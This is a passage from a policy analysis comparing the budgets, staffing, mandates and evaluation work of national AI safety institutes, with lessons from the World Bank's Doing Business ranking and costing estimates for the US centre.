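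For the Doing Business 2020 report, World Bank staff altered Saudi Arabia's data so that the country overtook Jordan as the most improved, and withheld credit for some of Azerbaijan's reforms. The Bank was also selling Saudi Arabia advice, including on how to do better in Doing Business. Machen and colleagues warned that such contracts could look like payment for a higher rank.

The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* report on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021). External reviewers had wanted to keep the data but drop the overall index and ranking, partly because the weights were arbitrary. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group recommended against using indicators like these as explicit targets for reform. The Bank has since started another programme, B-READY. *Methodology Workshop Market Competition* (Nogués i Comas, 2026) describes the programme's market competition part, which covers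 public services and their implementation as well as regulations, and still produces scores.

A ranking of AI safety institutes would be at least as fragile as the Chinese result. For example, Australia's place in a ranking by budget depends on how many years its money covers, which is not established. An official could change that place without falsifying anything, by choosing the more convenient assumption.

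### What the AI safety institutes would need

The four cases suggest five conditions for a comparison that people can use to make decisions. The table shows which conditions the AI safety institutes meet in December 2026.

| Condition | Precedent | Do the institutes meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | The OECD's count of staff who work on competition | Partly, for how to run automated evaluations |
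| Figures supplied under common rules | The European survey of budgets and posts, despite its faults | No |
| Peers who can look inside | Nuclear review missions | Partly, between the UK and the US |
| An agreed standard for the bodies themselves | The IAEA's safety standards | No |
| An organiser with little stake in the result | Missing at the World Bank | Not yet |

The network's agreed practices for automated evaluations help institutes compare test results, but they do not define who counts as technical staff or when an evaluation is complete. The US centre's count of "more than 40 evaluations" may therefore not be comparable with a British count.

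Common figures would be the cheapest improvement. The network could send its members a one-page form each year, and the European survey's mistakes show what to put on it:

- money granted and money spent, for the same stated twelve months;
- approved posts and people actually in post;
- the share of both that goes on testing, grants, guidance and enforcement;
- evaluations completed, including unpublished ones.

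The third line matters most for the EU's AI Office, which could use it to report its testing staff separately from the staff who enforce the law. France could report what each member of INESIA contributes, which would be far more useful than the current blank. The last line would let the US centre take credit for work that officials have stopped it from publishing. Some governments might refuse to fill in that line, but readers would at least see that they had refused.

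Peer review is harder to arrange, but reviewers could judge things that a form can't capture, such as whether an institute's unpublished tests are any good. The British and American institutes, which have agreed to exchange staff, are closest to it, but their joint work on Kimi K3 examined a model rather than either institute. A nuclear-style mission would examine how an institute chooses its tests, keeps dangerous models contained and gets its findings to people who can act on them. It would also cover other national bodies involved in the work, such as the National Security Agency in the US and the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain.

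Secrecy is the main practical obstacle, because developers share unreleased models in confidence. Reviewers could still learn a good deal from an institute's methods, staffing and old test records without seeing a current model. A first round could be limited to those materials and to countries that already exchange classified information.

The reviewers would also need standards to judge an institute against. The nuclear teams had the IAEA's standards from the beginning, but the AI safety institutes have only their own mandates and some shared advice on testing. A standard for containing models during tests might be the easiest to agree on, since the UK institute has already published an account of its own failure and the changes it made afterwards.

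A British-run comparison would probably make Britain look good even if its staff were scrupulous, because the UK coordinates the network and has the largest established budget of any member. The OECD, which already does similar work for competition authorities, could organise it instead. So could a team drawn from several institutes, provided that the UK institute went through the same review as everyone else. The IAEA accepted the principle that the organiser should be reviewed too in 2024, when outside experts examined its own radiation safety rules (World Nuclear News, *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*).

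It is unclear whether any government has formally proposed peer review or common reporting for the institutes. The network's known joint work has been about how to test models. Peer review or common reporting would require its members to agree to let others examine how they spend their money and time.

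## Whether the differences can serve as benchmarks

The institutes do not yet report their funding and work in comparable terms, so anyone who uses one as a benchmark for another has to rely on the figures already published. American analysts often use such comparisons to argue that the US centre is too small. A foreign budget is good evidence that a government can run a certain kind of institute, but much weaker evidence of what another government should spend or which institute does better work.

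### The case for benchmarks

When two institutes do the same work on the same models, it is reasonable to ask what the richer one gets for its extra money. UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, have both tested three Chinese open-weight models: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. In their joint tests of Kimi K3, they gave the model up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) for each attempt at a simulated attack.

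A peer institute's budget is also evidence of what is feasible. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The UK institute has hired more than 100 technical staff despite the same problem. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the US should "be able to do stuff that UK AISI does", because the leading developers are American.

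Legislators also need some reference point. Neither the House bill's $20 million a year nor the withdrawn amendment's $100 million had a published costing. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, promised to "get that number right", Roll Call reported, but did not say how. The British figure has the advantage of coming from a working institute.

American lawmakers have cited developments abroad since the US institute was founded. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Joins Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* reports that in December 2023 a group of senators requested the institute's first $10 million and noted that the government had announced the institute at the British summit. In August 2026, Khanna (2026) used the joint British and American findings on Kimi K3 to press the Commerce Department about Chinese models. But Representative Jay Obernolte, who proposed the $100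 million, based his argument on the centre's workload. Most comparisons with British funding come from analysts and journalists.

#### How far behind is the US?

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the US centre's budget at about a tenth of the UK institute's. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, argues that the US should not devote fewer resources to the work than Australia, Canada and the UK. Its chart shows $30 million for the US centre, $36 million for Canada, $39 million for Singapore and more than $330 million for the UK.

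Those are total commitments over different periods. The American $30 million matches three years at $10 million, whereas Canada's money covers five years. Per year, the US centre gets more than the Canadian and Singaporean institutes, and probably more than the Australian one, so the claim that it lags behind its peers rests on the comparison with the UK.

The UK institute's budget alone cannot establish what is normal, and the target it implies for the US varies widely depending on how one adjusts for the size of the country. Matching its £60 million outright would take about $80 million a year, matching it per person about $390 million, and matching it as a share of GDP about $600 million.

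The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated that it would cost the US $850 million to match the share of government spending that the UK gives its AI safety institute. That result depends on what counts as government spending. The same method gives roughly $320 million when applied to all British public spending (about £1.3 trillion) and American federal spending (about $7 trillion). IFP itself recommends $84 million, which it based on the US centre's tasks.

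### Different mandates and the choice of weights

Critics of benchmarks can reply that the institutes have different kinds of mandates. Araujo and colleagues listed €46.5 million in setup funding for the EU's AI Office, about five times the US institute's annual budget at the time. But the office also had to prepare to regulate the whole European AI market, and there is no sensible way to compare fines with evaluations as measures of output.

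The America First Policy Institute argues that the US centre should get more money because, in its view, foreign institutes often have smaller mandates. It lists 15 tasks from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, on top of those the commerce secretary had already assigned. A count of tasks is about as crude as a count of publications, however, because the 15 range from helping to organise a hackathon to building and maintaining a whole set of national security evaluations.

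The objection rules out comparing the AI Office's total budget or output with any other body's, and it makes totals a poor guide for the other institutes too. Two institutes can still be compared on a function they share, though not exactly. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, told CSIS that research, testing and guidance reinforce each other. If a researcher designs a test, runs it and then writes advice from the results, any division of that person's salary among the three functions will be partly arbitrary.

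An overall ranking adds another problem because someone has to decide how much each function counts. The table below gives scores out of ten for three invented institutes. The last three columns show their overall scores with different weights on evaluations and guidance.

| Institute (illustrative) | Evaluations | Guidance | 75% evaluations, 25% guidance | 50% each | 25% evaluations, 75% guidance |
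|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | **7.5** | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.75 | **6.5** | 6.25 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 3.75 | 5.5 | **7.25** |

Changing the weights can put any of the three institutes first, even though their work stays the same. A leads when evaluations count for more than 60% of the total, C leads when they count for less than 37.5%, and B leads in between. The only safe conclusions are therefore those that hold under any weights. For example, an institute that scored 6 for evaluations and 5 for guidance would always rank below B, because B scores higher on both.

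#### Why output per pound fails for grants

Dividing output by cost does not solve the problem, and it works especially badly for an institute that mainly gives grants. These two institutes are also invented:

| Institute (illustrative) | Budget | Of which grants | Evaluations | Per £1 million of budget | Per £1 million spent in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | £10m | £8m | 4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| E | £10m | None | 10 | 1 | 1 |

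D looks less than half as productive as E if its grants count as a cost, and twice as productive if they don't. The first method gives D no credit for the work its grants funded, and the second leaves out most of what D spent its money on.

Adding the grantees' papers to D's output doesn't help much. Papers may appear years after the grant, so D could seem least productive in the years when it gave the most. Grantees often have other funders as well, and some would have done the research anyway. For an institute like Canada's, which funds researchers through CIFAR, it is better to ask whether the research would have happened without the grant and whether anyone has used it.

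### Too few institutes

Comparing the institutes may not show whether more money leads to more or better evaluations, because they also differ in access, host country and age, any of which could affect their evaluations. With only ten institutes, the correlation between budget and output would have to exceed about 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Controlling for the other three factors would raise that threshold to about 0.75.

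Only the British and American budgets have a firm period and status, and two points cannot test a trend because a straight line fits any two perfectly. Funding, age and access also tend to go together. The UK institute has the most money, is one of the two oldest and has the deepest documented voluntary access, so comparing it with the others cannot show which of these accounts for any difference in results. More years of data would be of limited help, since the US centre's appropriation has been the same for three years.

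Countries differ in so many ways at once that comparing their institutes can't show how many evaluations an extra £10 million pays for. A change at a single institute can be more informative. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 not to share new models with the UK institute, the institute's budget and staff stayed much the same. If it tested fewer models before release that month, the lost access is the likely reason. The UK institute's extra £120 million could similarly show the effect of money, if its access stays steady. One case is limited evidence, but it is better than a correlation across such different countries.

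### Secrecy and specialisation

Outsiders cannot see much of the work they would need to compare. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the US centre would test those companies' models in classified environments. The centre had not published most of its evaluations even before officials told it to pause its public reports.

The share of its work that an institute publishes depends on its developers, its subject and its government, and can change within a week. Multiplying each institute's published reports by an estimate of its secret work therefore wouldn't correct for secrecy, and any ranking by published output is unreliable. Readers can still compare the quality of the published reports, as long as they don't assume that the secret ones are equally good.

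Budd (2026) sent copies of his letter about the US centre to officials who could presumably read the centre's classified results, including the Treasury secretary and the director of the National Security Agency. A legislative committee or government auditor with the right clearances could compare secret evaluations and publish only the conclusions. The public would have to trust the reviewers, but would learn more than it can from counting web pages.

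Members of a network may also be right to specialise. CSIS argued in 2024 that sharing out the work could save time and money, and suggested using each member's advantages in expertise, capacity and funding. In a well-organised network, most institutes would do little or no work on several functions. A ranking across all functions would then place them lower for avoiding duplication.

The objection is sound when the members have agreed to divide the work. In 2024, CSIS thought it was too early to assign responsibilities, which members then shared equally by default. It is unclear whether they have agreed on a division since. An institute should not lose credit for leaving a job alone if a mandate or agreement had already given it to someone else, but without one, any institute could excuse its weakest area as someone else's speciality.

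Because the institutes specialise, the network can also be benchmarked as a whole, by whether it can do each important job. If no member could test whether models could help someone make biological weapons, for example, that would matter more than how the members ranked on cyber testing.

### What a published ranking would reward

The people who run an institute would soon learn what a ranking counted. If officials allowed publication, the US centre could most easily raise its number of published evaluations by running more quick tests of Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without the developer's permission. The UK institute could split each long report into several short ones. Neither change would make anyone safer, and both would be milder than what happened at the World Bank.

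A ranking would have these effects only if it were influential, and no comparison published so far seems to be. When a legislator compares two institutes once, using figures they produced for other purposes, the institutes have little chance to adjust their behaviour. The danger is a regular league table that ministers care about. Publishing each institute's figures without an overall score would reduce that danger, although journalists could still build a ranking from them.

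Ministers who expect their budgets to be compared with other countries' similarly have a reason to announce several years of funding as one large sum, because it looks better on a chart like the America First Policy Institute's.

### Testing models in Britain and America

Model testing is the best function on which to compare the two institutes, because both governments require it and the institutes have tested some of the same models.

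| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models that both tested | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 | The same three |
| Main subjects in published reports on Chinese models | Cyber | Cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics |
| Tests unreleased closed models? | Yes | Yes |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, not all testers | 20 to 30 full-time employees |
| Budget for testing alone | Not established | Not established |

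The US staff figure comes from the America First Policy Institute. It fits Transformer's report that the UK institute had more than three times as many people.

The US centre's published work on Chinese models covers more subjects. NIST tested Kimi K2 Thinking in four areas and found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which the centre had tested earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute studies cyber-attacks in more depth. It uses short tasks at four levels of difficulty to test particular skills, and simulated networks to see whether a model can carry out a long attack on its own. Where their work overlaps, the two institutes reach similar conclusions about how far behind open-weight models are.

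Where the work of the centre and the UK institute overlaps, the gap in quality is therefore much smaller than the gap in budget. FAS likewise praises the centre for consistently producing rigorous evaluations despite underinvestment. This is evidence against treating an eightfold difference in budget as an eightfold difference in ability. The centre could still be doing far less than the UK institute on closed models, where most of the work is secret and developers credit the British testers with more findings in their documents.

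The American centre's three appropriations total $30 million, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. This gives a rough upper limit of $750,000 on the average cost of an evaluation, or $1 million if the centre's $10 million loan is included. The true average must be lower, because the money also paid for guidance and the third year was not over. No British count using the same definition is available for comparison.

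Some costs would be impossible to separate even with complete accounts. The UK institute built the simulated network that both institutes used to test Kimi K3. An accountant could charge the network entirely to the UK institute, split its cost evenly, or divide it according to how often each institute used it. All three methods are defensible, but each would give a different cost per evaluation.

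Other agencies' contributions are nearly as hard to divide. IFP expects the US centre to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with departments such as Energy and Homeland Security. The National Cyber Security Centre similarly contributes to British cyber work. NIST's services to the US centre and the UK institute's use of public computers could be priced, but nobody has published the prices.

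### Guides and tools in Japan and Singapore

Japan's institute mostly helps other people test AI systems, and some of Singapore's best-known work has the same purpose. Araujo and colleagues' 2024 table lists evaluations and standards as the Japanese institute's activities but research as the Singaporean institute's, so a reader relying on it might not compare the two.

Japan's institute publishes guides to evaluating and attacking AI systems. It built on business guidelines that the economy ministry had published before the institute existed. Singapore has Project Moonshot, a software toolkit for testing language models, unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot. CSIS listed it beside the UK institute's Inspect, but the AI Verify Foundation runs it, not Singapore's institute.

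Cost per output cannot be calculated here, because Japan's budget is not established and Singapore's figure leaves out the foundation. Counting users would be unfair, because programmers who contribute to a public toolkit leave a record, while someone who reads a guide and changes a company's testing plan usually does not.

The products are easier to compare. A guide can apply to almost any model, but its readers need enough skill to design their own tests. A toolkit is quicker for beginners, though it may lead them to run only the tests it already contains. A government could give the guide to one team and the toolkit to another, then compare which flaws each team finds in a model with known flaws. The result would help a new institute decide whether to adopt the guide, the toolkit or both, but it would not show whether Japan or Singapore spends its money better.

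### Three substitutes for a ranking

#### An institute's own past

Comparing an institute with its earlier self avoids most of the problems with foreign comparisons, because its country, accounting rules and host usually stay the same. The US centre had about a dozen staff in autumn 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues. It now has 20 to 30 on the same annual appropriation, with some help from the loan. In 2024 it published two evaluations, both jointly with the UK institute, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40.

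The centre can also be judged against what its first money was for. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) quotes the senators' letter, which said NIST would hire more staff, speed up work on testing environments and fund joint research. The centre has clearly hired more staff, and its evaluations suggest progress on testing environments. MeriTalk reported Obernolte as saying that the institute had "many of the same functions" under both administrations, so its 2025 name change does not make the comparison meaningless.

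Comparing an institute with its own past doesn't account for improvements in AI models. No model had completed the UK institute's simulated attack before April 2026, but by July four publicly released closed models had. An institute that repeated its 2024 tests every year would have a steady record while falling further behind the models. The comparison also can't show whether the institute was large enough to begin with.

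#### An institute's own mandate

An institute can be judged by whether it does the work its government asked for. Khanna took this approach when he complained that the US centre had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda, which the AI Action Plan required it to study. His complaint did not depend on comparing the centre with other countries' institutes.

How well a mandate serves as a benchmark depends on its wording. The UK institute's website describes its purpose as understanding advanced AI and developing ways to reduce its risks, which is so broad that the institute could hardly fail to meet it. The bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) is more specific. It lists American models, models from foreign adversaries and security flaws that result from AI, but it also lets the director evaluate any other system that seems relevant, which would cover almost any test.

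When an institute has a long mandate, some of its failures may be the government's fault. The America First Policy Institute says the US centre has more missions than people. IFP also points out that the AI Action Plan only lists what agencies "should" do, which is not legally binding. A fair list of assigned and completed tasks should therefore also record whether the government gave the institute the means to do each one.

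#### The minimum capacity for a task

Without a benchmark, the best way to decide how much money an institute needs is to pick a task and work out what it would cost. Obernolte told the committee in June that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". FedScoop reported that at the July hearing he expected the answer to be "closer to $100 million a year" but still wanted help working it out. He was probably right to be cautious, because the answer depends on which tasks Congress wants done and how thoroughly.

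IFP has published the most detailed estimate of the staff and other costs of a fully equipped centre. To produce it, IFP grouped the centre's tasks into four areas and spoke to people at evaluation organisations.

| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5m |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7m |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2m |
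| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32m |
| **Total** | **Up to $84m** |

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other expenses. If the $13.7 million is all for staff, it would pay for about 39 people, more than the centre now employs. Computing would cost less than $6 million by IFP's percentages. Staff cost much more, partly because testers have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or the question was faulty.

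IFP's estimate uses the same salary for everyone, which IFP admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. IFP also notes that tests can be used for years once built, so development costs might fall, and that other agencies could share some of the work. Because IFP wants the centre to grow, another group should check its staffing assumptions.

IFP also estimated that a limited centre would cost $26 million a year. It could test new models for the most serious risks and write basic standards, but would have little time for other agencies or foreign partners. The White House asked Congress for almost the same amount, $27 million, for fiscal 2027, in a request that predates Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The $20 million in the House bill is below both figures. Bullock told Transformer that this amount would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit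 better".

Foreign institutes are still useful under this approach. IFP checked its estimates against the UK institute's staffing, which is a sensible way to catch a large mistake. If the estimate for a testing team were 1,000 people, the British example would be a good reason to doubt it. The check is less convincing when the estimate was partly based on the British example, because the two would then tend to match.

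Smaller countries could use the same method. At IFP's rates, ten testers with overheads, contracts and computing would cost about $4.5 million a year. That would fit within Canada's average of $7 million but leave much less for grants. A government with less money could pay for guidance or a few specialists and rely on another institute's tests.

A costing can't cover everything a testing team needs, because money doesn't buy early access to models, security clearances or officials who will act on the team's results. Transformer warned that even a budget as large as the UK institute's might not give the US centre the authority to do its job. The House bill already calls for a study of whether the centre should have more money and powers, and Congress could ask for that study to cost each task separately. Members could then see which tasks $20 million would pay for before they voted on it.
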